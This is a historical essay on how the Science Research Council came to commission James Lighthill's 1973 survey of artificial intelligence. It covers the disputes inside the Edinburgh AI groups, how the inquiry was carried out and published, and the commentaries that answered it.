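# How the Science Research Council commissioned James Lighthill's 1973 survey of artificial intelligence

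## British AI research and its quarrels before September 1971

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence (AI). According to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *Lighthill Michael James* (2024), a catalogue of Lighthill's papers, Flowers wanted an account of the subject's achievements, practitioners, promise and needs as "an aid to policy formulation". Lighthill submitted his survey in 1972, and the SRC published it in 1973 with four commentaries, as *Artificial Intelligence: a paper symposium*.

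Artificial intelligence was then a small field. Its researchers wrote programs to play games, prove theorems, analyse sentences and interpret pictures, and a few were building robots. In Britain most of this work depended on public grants, and members of the largest group, at the University of Edinburgh, had quarrelled over what the work was for.

### The Council and the groups it paid

The government set up the SRC in 1965. The American computer scientist John McCarthy called it the main funding body for British university science in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. Researchers applied to the Council for grants, and specialist committees, each under one of its boards, advised on the applications.

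AI came under two of the Science Research Council's boards. The Engineering Board had a Computing Science Committee, which dealt with machine intelligence along with the rest of computing. The Science Board had a Biological Sciences Committee, which was interested in what could be learned about brains and behaviour from computer models. In the introduction to his survey, reproduced online in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill noted that the Council already held specialised reports on AI's contribution to practical aims and to basic neurobiology. The Engineering Board provided the money from its computer science budget. Computing specialists might therefore decide on a psychologist's application to study memory using computers, while a robot meant to serve both engineering and psychology belonged wholly to neither board. The Medical Research Council, a separate body, also supported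 some of the work on perception and behaviour.

British interest in artificial intelligence was wider than the big grants suggest. In October 1964 Max Clowes, who worked on machine vision, wrote to the British Computer Society to propose a study group on artificial intelligence and the simulation of behaviour. By May 1965 the group had 60 members, including people from IBM, the Ministry of Aviation, the Bank of England and the BBC. Two of the five people on its first steering committee were psychologists. In *The Early Days of the AISB*, Alonso (2024) uses the membership list to argue against the common belief that British AI research was confined to Edinburgh.

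The other main university group was at Sussex. Stuart Sutherland led experimental psychology there and Clowes joined later, so AI at Sussex developed close to the study of vision and behaviour. At Aberdeen, a small group under Ted Elcock worked on programming languages in which the user states the desired result and the machine finds the steps. Essex had a young computer science department under Tony Brooker, a pioneer of programming languages who had come from Manchester. None of these universities had anything on the scale of Edinburgh, so the Council's worries about AI were mostly about Edinburgh.

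### How Michie built the Edinburgh group

As a teenager during the war, Donald Michie joined the codebreaking section at Bletchley Park run by the mathematician Max Newman. There he encountered computing and came to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. After the war he trained as a geneticist. *Mice, Marx, and the Machine*, a paper given at a history of science conference in July 2026, credits him with founding AI research in Britain almost single-handedly. That gives him too much credit, considering Clowes's 60 members, but it is close to right about the institutions.

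Michie could not get access to a digital computer for his early work, so he used matchboxes to make MENACE, a device that learned to play noughts and crosses (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024, *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*). Each matchbox represented a position that the player might face, and coloured beads inside it represented the possible moves. The operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random. After a win, the operator added beads of the colours played, and after a loss removed them, so that good moves became more likely over many games. MENACE was a very early example of what is now called reinforcement learning.

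In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Jim Howe dates the group from 1963, when Michie, then Reader in Surgical Science, set up a few researchers in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. In January 1965 the University made the group the Experimental Programming Unit, with Michie as director. In October 1966 it created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception around Michie and two newcomers from Cambridge.

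Richard Gregory was a perceptual psychologist known for his work on visual illusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins was a more surprising recruit because he was professor of theoretical chemistry at Cambridge. The Royal Society had elected him a Fellow in 1958 for his research on the structure of molecules. During the 1960s he grew interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information, and he saw computers as a way to study these processes precisely.

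Accounts differ slightly on who sought out whom. Howe says that Gregory and Longuet-Higgins were already planning an institute for brain research when Michie persuaded them to join him. Jon Bushell, a Royal Society archivist who wrote about Longuet-Higgins's papers in 2025, says that the two were looking for a university to support their plan and chose Edinburgh after encouraging talks with Michie. The accounts are largely compatible, and in both the two men arrived with their own programme. They moved in 1967.

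The SRC funded the new department from the start, through a large grant that Michie, Gregory and Longuet-Higgins held jointly. It also gave Longuet-Higgins a senior research fellowship, for which, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, he gave up his Cambridge post. A year later he became a Royal Society Research Professor. He held that position until he retired in 1988, and during that time his salary did not depend on the department or on Michie's success in raising money for it.

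Each founder kept a unit inside the department. Michie had the Experimental Programming Unit, Gregory the Bionics Research Laboratory and Longuet-Higgins the Theoretical Section. A robot project was meant to bring the units together. The SRC and the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, paid for it. Its staff included programmers from Michie's side, such as Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall, and Stephen Salter, an engineer from Gregory's laboratory. The first version of the robot, Freddy, ran from 1969 to 1971. Michie saw it as a way to find the design principles of intelligent robots. Gregory could hope to learn from it what any seeing creature must do to make sense of a scene.

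### What Edinburgh had to show

By the end of the 1960s Edinburgh was one of the few centres in the world for AI, along with Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon. Michie had started a series of Machine Intelligence workshops in September 1965, and their published volumes included work from across the field. Popplestone and Burstall designed POP-2, a programming language that handled symbols and lists as well as numbers. Much of the later British research and teaching in AI relied on it. POP-2 ran on a multi-access system, which let several people at separate terminals use one computer at the same time. It was the second such system to open in Britain. In 1969 Michie and Howe founded Conversational Software Ltd to sell the language.

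The department and its neighbours also attracted very able young people. Bernard Meltzer, who ran a separate Metamathematics Unit for automated reasoning, gathered Robert Kowalski, Patrick Hayes, Gordon Plotkin, Alan Bundy, Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, nearly all of whom became leading figures. In 1971 Kowalski and Donald Kuehner published a method for drawing conclusions from statements in formal logic, and a restricted form of it became the basis of the programming language Prolog. Thorne, Bratley and Dewar wrote a program for analysing English syntax that anticipated a well-known American technique. In 1969 David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, working in the Theoretical Section, described a simple neural network that learned to pair patterns by strengthening the links between units active together.

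These results came from quite different kinds of work, and the robot was not the strongest of them in 1971. Its successor, Freddy II, assembled toy wooden models from a jumbled heap of parts in 1973, the achievement people most often cite for the earlier robot. Freddy II used a camera to find and identify the pieces and could move the heap about when some parts hid others. Anyone at the Council who reviewed the grant in 1971 had only the earlier machine to go by.

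### The breakdown of the partnership

Howe dates the trouble from the beginning of the collaboration. The University of Edinburgh's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* contains the same judgement in almost the same words, so the two count as one source. Howe was well placed to judge, since he took over Gregory's laboratory in 1970 and later headed the department that came out of the affair.

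Some of the friction was about administration. Gregory had chaired the department and handled much of its routine business. In 1970 he left for Bristol, where the Medical Research Council had agreed to fund a Brain and Perception Laboratory for him. Bushell presents this as a good offer that Gregory took up. Lighthill attributed the move to the difficulties at Edinburgh, in a 1982 letter that the historian Jon Agar found in Lighthill's papers (*What is science for?*, 2020). Lighthill was defending his own report at the time, but both explanations could be true. After Gregory left, the remaining founders could not agree on who would take over the administration. Matters became serious enough for the University to consider moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a department separate from Michie's.

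The University chose a looser federation. It turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and gave each group departmental status. Michie's unit became the Department of Machine Intelligence, Howe kept the Bionics Research Laboratory, and Meltzer's unit joined as the Department of Computational Logic. Longuet-Higgins's section became the Theoretical Psychology Unit, a name that disgusted some of the local psychologists. The new structure did not reduce the tension among the senior staff, and the University scrapped it in 1974.

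A disagreement over what AI was underlay the quarrel about administration. Michie considered machine intelligence a major goal of computing science, with a theory of its own. He stated this most clearly a little later, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), where he gave the field the aim of finding "a systematic theory of intelligent processes" wherever such processes occur. On this view, a chess program or a robot can add to the theory even if no human mind works the same way. Michie disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it emphasised artefacts.

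Longuet-Higgins thought of AI as a method that existing sciences could use. In 1969 he founded an interdisciplinary group at Edinburgh called the School of Epistemics, and he defined epistemics as building formal models of the processes by which people perceive, reason, use language and so come to know things. A program that models these processes is a hypothesis about people. Making it complete enough to run exposes gaps that can go unnoticed in a verbal theory, and researchers can compare its behaviour with human behaviour. In his 1973 commentary he wrote that AI was justified mainly by "the light it can throw upon human intellectual activity". If he was right, a robot that assembled toys by methods unlike any animal's might be useful engineering but would add little to science.

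Michie had already drawn the gap between these positions in a survey of university computing research that the SRC published in 1965. He pictured the field as a dumb-bell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the central nervous system at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. He placed machine intelligence at the computing end, near the bridge. Agar thinks Lighthill's later map of AI is so similar that Lighthill must have taken it from this drawing, directly or at second hand. The Edinburgh department was in effect an attempt to build the bridge. Its founders could share a building and a grant while disagreeing about whether connecting the two fields would be fruitful, but sharing became harder when space and money were short.

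The groups' most obvious shortage was of computer time. They competed for access to the same equipment, and robot work was particularly demanding because a program that controls a camera and a hand cannot be delayed for long. Most American researchers used the PDP-10, a large Digital Equipment Corporation machine also sold as the DECsystem-10. Edinburgh's own systems ran different software, so a group that wanted to try or build on an American program often had to rewrite it. Buying a PDP-10 would have removed that obstacle, but it would also have meant spending a great deal of public money abroad when government policy favoured British computers. Chilton Computing's account attributes the pressure for the purchase to Edinburgh alone, while Bushell says Sussex also asked for American hardware.

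The AI groups had limited sympathy elsewhere in the University. They taught only a few students, all postgraduates, and the diploma course in machine intelligence began with five. James Fleck, a sociologist of British AI quoted by Agar, found that the concentration of talent, the "surfeit of publicity" and above all the predominance of research over teaching made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads. Fleck also described Michie's manner of running large projects as "swashbuckling". That manner had won the department its grants and its company, but it probably did not help Michie's relations with colleagues who taught first-year classes.

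### Why the Council grew uneasy

The Council had funded the robot as a partnership between Michie, Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. By the end of 1970, Gregory was in Bristol and Longuet-Higgins, who doubted the whole approach, was close to leaving the department. The project's claim to serve psychology as well as engineering had rested largely on those two men. The robot now looked much more like Michie's own project, and the Computing Science Committee would have to judge it as such. According to Bushell, the Council was also concerned by the early 1970s that British AI was failing to deliver the results its researchers had promised. The request for an American computer made the project more expensive to continue.

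Howe wrote that the SRC learned of the discord and reacted by inviting Lighthill to review the field. He was close to the events, though he wrote more than thirty years after them. Lighthill did not mention quarrels in his introduction. He wrote that the Council needed a general view of AI because applications for research had become so numerous and came from so many disciplines. The two accounts could both be true, since the committees had to decide on more and more requests in a field whose best-known British practitioners disagreed about what it was.

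## How Flowers chose Lighthill and how the inquiry was done, September 1971 to March 1972

On 20 September 1971 Flowers wrote to Lighthill to ask for the survey. Agar found the letter among Lighthill's papers at University College London. Flowers thought AI had promise, but he warned of "plausible charlatans" and admitted that it was hard to make informed judgments about the subject.

The milder public reason was that applications were growing in number and variety. Lighthill (1972) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Council's chairman had decided to supplement the specialists' advice with "an independent report by someone outside the AI field".

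Both explanations describe a Council that had trouble telling good proposals from bad, but they suggest different remedies. A committee with too many applications can find more referees, but one that fears being deceived by fluent applicants gains little from asking their colleagues and has a reason to look for someone independent of them. Flowers's phrase about charlatans does not establish that he meant Michie's group, though readers who know what followed may assume so. He was describing a hazard of the field, and he also thought well of its prospects.

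Many later accounts date the commission to 1972 because the dates readers could see were all from that year. The printed survey is dated July 1972, and Lighthill wrote some of his letters of inquiry that February. Flowers's letter of September 1971 stayed in Lighthill's private papers. The Centre for Scientific Archives also gives September 1971, but its catalogue describes those same papers, so it is not separate evidence. The earlier date shows that Flowers went to an outsider before the Council had published its own computing advisers' views.

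### The advice the Council already had

Those advisers were working on a *Policy and Programme Review of Research and Training in Computing Science*, which the SRC published in June 1972. In an appendix to this Computing Science Review, a panel on long-range computing research favoured machine intelligence. But alongside the panel's report, Agar quotes a complaint that the only postgraduate course, at Edinburgh, put too much weight on conventional mathematics and logic and missed what Americans regarded as the essence of the subject.

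For the biological side, the SRC and the Medical Research Council had a joint panel on neurobiology. The two panels followed the division between the Council's boards. Lighthill later argued that computing and the study of the brain were separate subjects, and that the robot research supposed to join them was the weak part. The Council's advisory arrangements had already divided the field along the same line before he wrote his report.

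Fleck wrote in his 1982 history of British AI that Flowers gave the disagreements recorded in the Computing Science Review as a reason for commissioning Lighthill. Flowers wrote to Lighthill about nine months before the Review came out, so he cannot have been reacting to the finished text. But a policy review takes months to prepare, and as the Council's chairman he would have heard about a dispute among the contributors long before publication. He may also have cited the Review afterwards because it was a public document. The disagreements are therefore a safer explanation for the commission than the Review itself.

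These dates also affect how to read Lighthill's remark that the Council already held specialised reports on AI. The Review was in print by July 1972, but it could only have existed in part or in draft when Flowers approached Lighthill.

### Why an outsider

In 1971 almost anyone in Britain who knew AI well enough to judge it also stood to gain or lose from the verdict. Michie and Longuet-Higgins depended on research grants and disagreed about what the subject was. Sussex, like Edinburgh, wanted American hardware. If any of them had written the report, the others would have seen it as an attempt to win the dispute. An American specialist would have had no SRC grant to protect, but would probably have come from one of the laboratories Edinburgh wanted to match and used the computer Edinburgh wanted to buy.

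A lay author also suited the survey's readers. Lighthill described it as a personal view that might help "other lay persons such as Council members" before they studied the specialists' reports, so in principle it was only a preparation for those reports. He promised no more than an account of how AI looked to a layman after two months.

In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) doubted that such an opinion stays within its intended role. A former civil servant, he considered the commission an example of the British establishment's habit of asking an expert known for "sound views" to pronounce on a controversial matter, as it had done on accounting standards and export credits. He had once served on a government research board and a jury in the same period, and noticed that both groups behaved alike. Their members were sensible and well-meaning, but they stayed silent on questions they could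 not judge until somebody offered a strong opinion, and then built their common view around it.

If Lam was right, one confident outsider could count for more with the Council than many careful specialist reports. Lam's phrase is also awkward for the Council's claim to independence, because people who pick an expert for his sound views must already have some idea what those views are. Michie took this habit as the first lesson of the affair in *Lighthill 17 years on*, a reply printed with Lam's article.

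### Why Lighthill

Lighthill was 47 and held the Lucasian chair at Cambridge, which had once been Isaac Newton's. He studied the mathematics of moving fluids. A paper he published in 1952 founded aeroacoustics, the study of the sound that moving air makes, which mattered a good deal to builders of jet engines. According to an obituary by David Crighton that Agar cites, Lighthill held the paper back for sixteen months to rewrite it in a form engine designers would understand.

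Lighthill left a chair at Manchester in 1959 to direct the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government's centre for aviation research. There he was responsible for chemists, metallurgists and physicists as well as aerodynamicists. He later founded the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications because he thought the existing national societies gave applied mathematics too little support. He served as its first president from 1965 to 1967. By the early 1970s he had also taken up biological problems. He had some familiarity with computing, since he chaired the steering committee of the Experimental Cartography Unit, which worked on storing map data in computers.

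In his introduction, Lighthill wrote that the chairman had wanted someone with wide experience of research that crossed mathematics, engineering and biology. The description fits Lighthill almost perfectly, but he wrote it himself after his appointment.

Flowers may have thought of Lighthill because he already knew him. The Centre for Scientific Archives' *FLOWERS, Brian Hilton*, a catalogue of Flowers's papers, shows that Flowers became professor of theoretical physics at Manchester in 1958, so the two men were colleagues there for about a year. But that hardly explains why he thought Lighthill was right for this task.

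Agar infers that Lighthill appealed to Flowers because he had shown he would tell a public body when he thought an ambitious programme was a poor use of its money. In 1966 Lighthill had joined a panel reviewing the Culham Laboratory, the centre of British nuclear fusion research. He and Frank Jones, of the electronics company Mullard, disagreed with the rest of the panel and wrote a minority report against the British fusion effort. Flowers had worked for years at Harwell, the atomic energy laboratory, and was well placed to hear about the dissent. But no known document gives the fusion report as a reason for choosing Lighthill.

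### Thirty-nine days' work

Lighthill worked by reading, and by writing and talking to people. His papers contain a draft letter of inquiry and a document headed "Investigation of artificial intelligence research", which lists outside people to approach. Agar names four computer scientists from the list, including Roger Needham of Cambridge and Tony Brooker of Essex. He also names nine people from neurobiology, linguistics and neighbouring subjects, including the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner and four who worked on speech. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins were on the list too. Michie is not among the names Agar gives from it, although Lighthill did write to him.

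Lighthill's rough notes of the replies show that he went beyond the list. He also heard from Tom Kilburn, who had built some of the first computers at Manchester, from the psychologist Donald Broadbent, and from Christopher Strachey, who led research on programming languages at Oxford. Strachey's answer is dated 15 February 1972. Lighthill wrote to Michie the next day, five weeks before he finished the survey.

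The inquiry included a meeting at Edinburgh. Lighthill also arranged a briefing from someone outside the AI groups, the geophysicist Alan Cook. He wrote to Cook on 18 February and congratulated him on his upcoming move from a chair at Edinburgh to one at Cambridge. Agar thinks the briefing could have been particularly frank, because Cook was leaving Edinburgh and joining Lighthill's own university. Cook probably knew more about the AI department's reputation among its neighbours than about the quality of its programs.

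Lighthill sent his report to Flowers on 23 March 1972. A later estimate of his expenses lists 39 whole days of work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all. Thirty-nine days is nearly eight working weeks, which agrees well with the "two months" given in the published survey. The two months therefore refer to time spent on the inquiry, which Lighthill carried out between September and March while he also held a chair at Cambridge. The estimate may include some work after March, in which case the original report took him fewer than 39 days.

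Two months was short for a field that drew on logic, engineering, linguistics and neurophysiology. Lighthill named 51 people in his introduction, so he had less than a day for each of them even if he read nothing. He acknowledged that his studies were limited, but he gave readers no way to check them. McCarthy noticed that the survey refers to a great many authors but to no specific papers. Readers therefore cannot tell which results Lighthill had looked at. Crighton had admired Lighthill's 1952 paper for citing no earlier work, but that paper started a new theory, so the lack of citations was a mark of originality.

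### The dispute over whom he consulted

Michie objected that nobody had asked the leading Americans for their views. In January 1980, according to Agar, he drafted a paper for a House of Lords committee, in the form of a letter to *Nature*. In it, he still complained that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and distracted, and had not consulted enough experts, especially abroad.

At first, Lighthill's introduction seems to refute him. It names 51 people, including leading American researchers such as McCarthy at Stanford, Marvin Minsky and Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael at the Stanford Research Institute.

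But Lighthill never claimed to have consulted everyone he named. He wrote that the survey owed much to published work and to "private written communications and spoken comments by numerous individuals, including the following". The sentence is ambiguous, because the list may include people whose published work he used as well as people who wrote or spoke to him. On that reading, a researcher could be listed without ever hearing from Lighthill. McCarthy read it this way and described the names as those of "authors whose works he consulted". He was on the list himself and would have known whether Lighthill had contacted him.

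Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Everyone whom Agar names from the plan of inquiry or the notes of replies worked in Britain. Lighthill could have listed Winograd without corresponding with him, since he discussed Winograd's doctoral thesis in a postscript. Three people in the plan, the computer scientist Peter Landin and the phoneticians Dennis Fry and Adrian Fourcin, are not on the printed list, which suggests that Lighthill named people whose work or comments he had found useful rather than everyone he had corresponded with. Michie was probably right about the Americans, but the evidence doesn't prove it, because a conversation with a visitor would have left no letter.

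The British side of the consultation was much stronger and included people whose grants were at stake. At least a dozen of the 51 belonged to the Edinburgh groups, from Michie and Meltzer to junior researchers such as Willshaw. Lighthill also named Elcock at Aberdeen, Clowes and Sutherland at Sussex, and Michael Swann, who as Principal of Edinburgh University had to deal with the department's troubles. He thanked his informants for help "readily given in reply to his many requests". The list has gaps, including Robert Kowalski, whose work on logic became among the most influential done at Edinburgh.

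The lack of American replies did distort the inquiry, however. Three of the four leading centres of AI were in the United States, and researchers there had no part in the Edinburgh quarrel. Because the inquiry was conducted by letter and conversation within Britain, it gave a great deal of weight to people who were in the quarrel or had watched it from nearby. Lighthill could learn from American papers what a program did, but he was less likely to learn why American researchers thought that robots, language and problem solving belonged in one subject. His verdict came to depend on that question.

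### The Council's steer and Lighthill's own convictions

Lighthill and the Council both presented the survey as independent. Agar argues that the Council gave it a preliminary steer, and Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), drawing on Agar, calls the steer quite strong. Bushell connects it with the Council's worry about the price of American computers. That worry gave the Council a reason to welcome an unfavourable report, but it does not show that Flowers asked for one.

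The September letter is better evidence. In it, Flowers warned Lighthill about charlatans before Lighthill had begun his reading, and such a warning is likely to affect what a newcomer notices. It could help explain why Lighthill paid so much attention to extravagant predictions and their failure. But Flowers also wrote of the field's promise and asked about its needs, which an author who wanted to recommend more money could have taken as an invitation to do so. The letter also does not explain why Lighthill eventually argued that AI was not a single subject, an argument that accused no one of fraud.

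Agar traces that argument to a principle Lighthill held throughout his working life, that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. In the early 1960s he was telling fellow mathematicians that a successful school of applied mathematics needs some members in close contact with places "where the work is successfully applied". He pictured the subject as a quadrilateral with rigorous reasoning, numerical computation, physical argument and practical application at its corners, and he expected an applied mathematician to cover all four and the links between them. Someone with these convictions would naturally ask a robot builder what the robot was for. Lighthill had held them for at least a decade, so his doubts need not have come from Flowers.

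The principle explains less than it seems to. Michie had aimed his projects at industrial uses and had helped to found a company to sell POP-2, which should have counted in his favour. Agar wonders whether Lighthill did not know this or disregarded it. Lighthill also approved of using computers to model the brain, which he described as the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake". That work would have failed a strict test of practical use. He asked that it take proper account of experimental data, so his standard seems to have been wider than the one Agar attributes to him. He wanted research to meet a practical need or take account of observations, and he did not think that building robots did either.

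The steer and the principle may both explain the outcome. If Flowers knew what Lighthill thought about research and its uses, and had the fusion report in mind, he influenced the outcome simply by choosing Lighthill, who could then write exactly what he believed. But that account depends on Agar's inference about the fusion report. The documents do show that Flowers gave Lighthill a warning at the outset, and that Lighthill already had strong opinions.

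## From confidential report to published debate, March 1972 to April 1973

Lighthill sent his report to Flowers as private advice. Flowers replied on 20 April 1972, and a week later Lighthill wrote back predicting that the report would be controversial. According to Agar, the plan at that stage was for a small group to write an "office view", apparently an agreed position for the Council's own use. Flowers would chair the group, and the other members would be Lighthill, Needham of Cambridge, Brooker of Essex, Sutherland of Sussex, the psychologist Donald Broadbent, and Giles Brindley, a physiologist at the Institute of Psychiatry in London.

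Nobody in the group came from Edinburgh, which kept the department's quarrel out of the discussion but also left the largest British centre with no part in drafting the Council's position. The group would not have been much of a check on Lighthill either, because he was a member and had already named every other member except Flowers and Brindley among the people whose work or comments he had used.

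### The leak, the cuts and the dates

Flowers put the report before the Council in a submission of his own, and Michie obtained a copy of its first thirty-five pages. It came from a correspondent known only as "J", who had got it from Freddy Lines. Agar takes Lines to be Alfred Lines, who, like Lighthill, had worked at Farnborough. The copy lacked two pages on individuals that the Council had read. In August 1972 Michie wrote an unpublished reply, *On first looking into Lighthill's "Artificial Intelligence"*, with a title adapted from Keats's sonnet on Chapman's Homer.

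Lighthill had meanwhile revised his text. The *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill FRS* (Harper and Powell, 2009) lists a typescript "as revised by Professor Lighthill July 1972", which explains why a report submitted in March is dated July in print. Lighthill writes in the printed text that "this published version" omits all specific comments on British research. If he wrote those words in July, he already expected the Council to publish.

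But Lighthill may have made the cuts later. In his commentary, dated August 1972, Sutherland objects to a statement that a group at Edinburgh was doing research on the brain. The published survey contains no such statement, so Sutherland must have read a fuller text. The group was probably Longuet-Higgins's, since he was the one at Edinburgh who studied memory and language as a psychologist would.

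The cuts spared individuals public judgment, but they also removed the part most relevant to the Council's decisions, since Flowers had asked about the field's practitioners and needs. In the printed version, Lighthill judged AI worldwide, and anyone who had heard of Edinburgh's robot could work out that his criticism applied to it. Michie could hardly rebut specific criticisms of his project that had been cut.

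The Council went on gathering opinions that autumn at a weekend meeting on AI, held at Swansea from 22 to 24 September. The meeting papers included a draft of Lighthill's report and comments by Needham. The printed commentaries by Needham, Longuet-Higgins and Michie all respond to Sutherland as well as to Lighthill, so they took their final form after August. Michie's cites an article he published in *Nature* on 23 February 1973, so that text was still changing in early 1973. The symposium by Lighthill and his commentators came out in April 1973, according to Fleck's history, Harper and Powell's catalogue and the Computer History Museum's entry for the volume.

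The Council did not usually publish advice of this kind, but it made an exception to stimulate discussion among British scientists before it decided how much to spend on AI and how to divide the money. Lighthill had recommended that the Council compare "different informed views" before deciding. He wrote that where military agencies paid for research, scientists tended to hide their disagreements in the hope of a larger total budget, and that a poorer country such as Britain could not afford that.

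### Three categories and a bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, included models of memory, vision and language as well as of brain tissue. He thought both had clear aims. Automation had to compete with ordinary engineering, and models of the brain had to fit experimental data.

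The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and building robots. Lighthill used "robot" broadly, for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted. He thought this work was justified mainly by what it could contribute to automation and brain research. If it contributed little, there was no reason to treat AI as one subject, and the Council could fund automation and brain research separately.

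Lighthill's scheme had the same shape as the dumb-bell Michie had drawn in 1964, but Lighthill put robots where Michie had left a question mark. This placed work that Michie regarded as computing in the doubtful middle category.

Lighthill found disappointments in all three categories. Ordinary control engineering had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators were satisfied that it would fail less than once in ten million landings, but AI methods for recognising patterns could not yet compete with conventional ones. A 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences had found little useful return on the large sums spent on machine translation. Computer models had given psychologists a new way of thinking, but some of the most remarkable discoveries about the visual cortex had been made without them.

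Lighthill thought robots had done worst. Machines with a camera and a hand used a lot of computer time just to tell apart objects of very different shapes. After twenty-five years of effort, the best chess programs played like experienced county club players. Yet some respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

### The combinatorial explosion

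Lighthill singled out one general cause of these failures, the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program may have to consider grows far faster than the problem itself. A program with three choices at every step has 81 possible sequences of four steps, 59,049 of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. A computer that checked a thousand sequences a second would need about forty days for the twenty-step problem. Better hardware alone could not make blind search practical for long problems, because a computer ten times faster would get only about two steps further in the same time.

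Programmers dealt with this by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a program's search. If a rule let the program discard one of the three choices at each step, the twenty-step problem would shrink from 3.5 billion sequences to about a million. Lighthill agreed that such rules worked. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that used detailed chemical knowledge to infer the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. But he held that the intelligence in the rules belonged to the people who supplied them, and that each set worked only for a narrow kind of problem. He considered a general-purpose program "as remote as ever".

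The best counterexample was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It conversed in typed English, accepting orders to stack blocks on an imaginary table, querying those that were ambiguous or impossible, and answering questions about what it had done. Lighthill called Winograd's thesis a pleasure to read and admitted that it had restored some researchers' belief in AI as a single subject.

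Lighthill kept to his verdict because even a large computer and very sophisticated programming had barely managed a slow conversation about a tiny world. In a larger world the program would need much more knowledge, and the possibilities would multiply again. He also said the thesis mattered most for the psychology of language, which belonged to category C. That classification suited his argument, but he had agreed that the program was properly a robot, so by his own definition the most impressive recent success in the field belonged to category B.

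Lighthill expected AI to split over the next twenty-five years. Work on automation would move closer to engineering, as in a £40 million programme the Japanese government had just announced for automating factory assembly, and work on models of the mind would join psychology and neurobiology. Either field might take over robot projects that were useful to it. The rest would lose prestige and then money. Lighthill knew that the Science Research Council had great influence over the field's future in Britain, so his forecast could help cause what it predicted.

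### Sutherland's defence and Needham's reply

Sutherland's commentary, which Chilton Computing reproduces with the others, is the fullest defence of category B. He kept the letter but used it to mean basic research. Its aim, he wrote, was to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and to describe them formally, whether or not they were cheap enough for industry or resembled anything in a brain. Lighthill had never considered this as an aim in its own right. Lighthill claimed to judge robot work by its own aims, but he had defined those aims mainly by their benefit to other fields.

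Sutherland also explained why a physical robot was useful. A camera picture of a box contains shadows and noise, so some lines in it are not edges of the box, and some edges are missing. The program has to use knowledge of solid shapes to work out where an edge should be, then check the picture again for faint signs of it. Researchers learned how hard this was only when they gave machines raw pictures. Lighthill had reported that many theorists now thought they could study robot reasoning without a robot, by giving a program written statements about the positions of blocks. This does not answer Sutherland's point, because whoever writes the statements has already done the hard work of interpreting the scene.

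Sutherland and Lighthill were closer on heuristics than they appeared. Sutherland accepted that blind search was hopeless and that nobody knew how to make a program invent its own heuristics. He replied that the purpose of basic AI was to find out how to express and combine such knowledge, and he called Lighthill's pessimism about large stores of knowledge almost "an act of faith". Neither could prove his case in 1972. Sutherland also rightly objected to Lighthill's suggestion that male scientists might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Lighthill had called the idea highly uncertain, but as Sutherland pointed out, a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

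Sutherland defended AI as a subject but criticised how it was done in Britain. He wrote that the country had little first-class basic work and that much British research was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. The complaint about Edinburgh's postgraduate course was his. He advised against spending a sum such as £1 million at once, and proposed sending young researchers to America, attracting Americans to Britain and supporting capable individuals for five to seven years. He also wanted the Council to consider a panel under its Science Board that would fund basic AI together with formal linguistics and the psychology of thought and language. Sutherland was an experimental psychologist at Sussex who admitted that he was no expert in AI, and he stood to benefit if the money moved closer to psychology.

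Needham worked in Cambridge's Computer Laboratory and largely agreed with Lighthill. He spent most of his commentary disputing Sutherland's claim that basic AI had given computing its important ideas. Programmers had long used backtracking, in which a program that fails returns to an earlier point and tries something else. Sixteen years earlier, in work on language, Needham had met the idea that a computer must handle grammar and meaning together. Lighthill had been more generous to AI on this point, crediting it with valuable programming languages, though he noted that ordinary computing laboratories had produced good ones too.

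Needham corrected Lighthill on one point, Lighthill's doubt that there were general principles for using heuristics. He cited a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael that shows when a search guided by estimates is certain to find the shortest path, though he did not expect many more such results. He considered "artificial intelligence" a "pernicious" label for a mixture of activities, and warned the Council against either rejecting them all or giving them privileged access to money. As a computer scientist, he had a stake in that advice because AI grants came out of the computing budget.

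### The two replies from Edinburgh

Longuet-Higgins welcomed the report and used it to attack the long-range panel in the Computing Science Review, which had grouped several topics under machine intelligence because none of them required the study of human thought. He said analytical chemistry would also qualify by that test. He argued that robot projects with practical aims should face the same questions about cost and chances of success as any other automation project. Longuet-Higgins, the founder whose own work Lighthill's categories favoured, was thus arguing against his former partner's claim to special support.

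Longuet-Higgins's one stated objection was that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. Understanding a computer requires studying its programs as well as its circuits, and he thought the same was true of people. He restated his case for treating programs as theories of the mind, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for the mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological study of thought and perception. His objection fits the title of category C better than its contents, because Lighthill had included the psychology of language and memory and had said that psychology gained most from the work. Longuet-Higgins also sympathised with Sutherland's basic AI, because he thought proving a theorem, reading bad handwriting and following a conversation at a party all drew on the same general skill.

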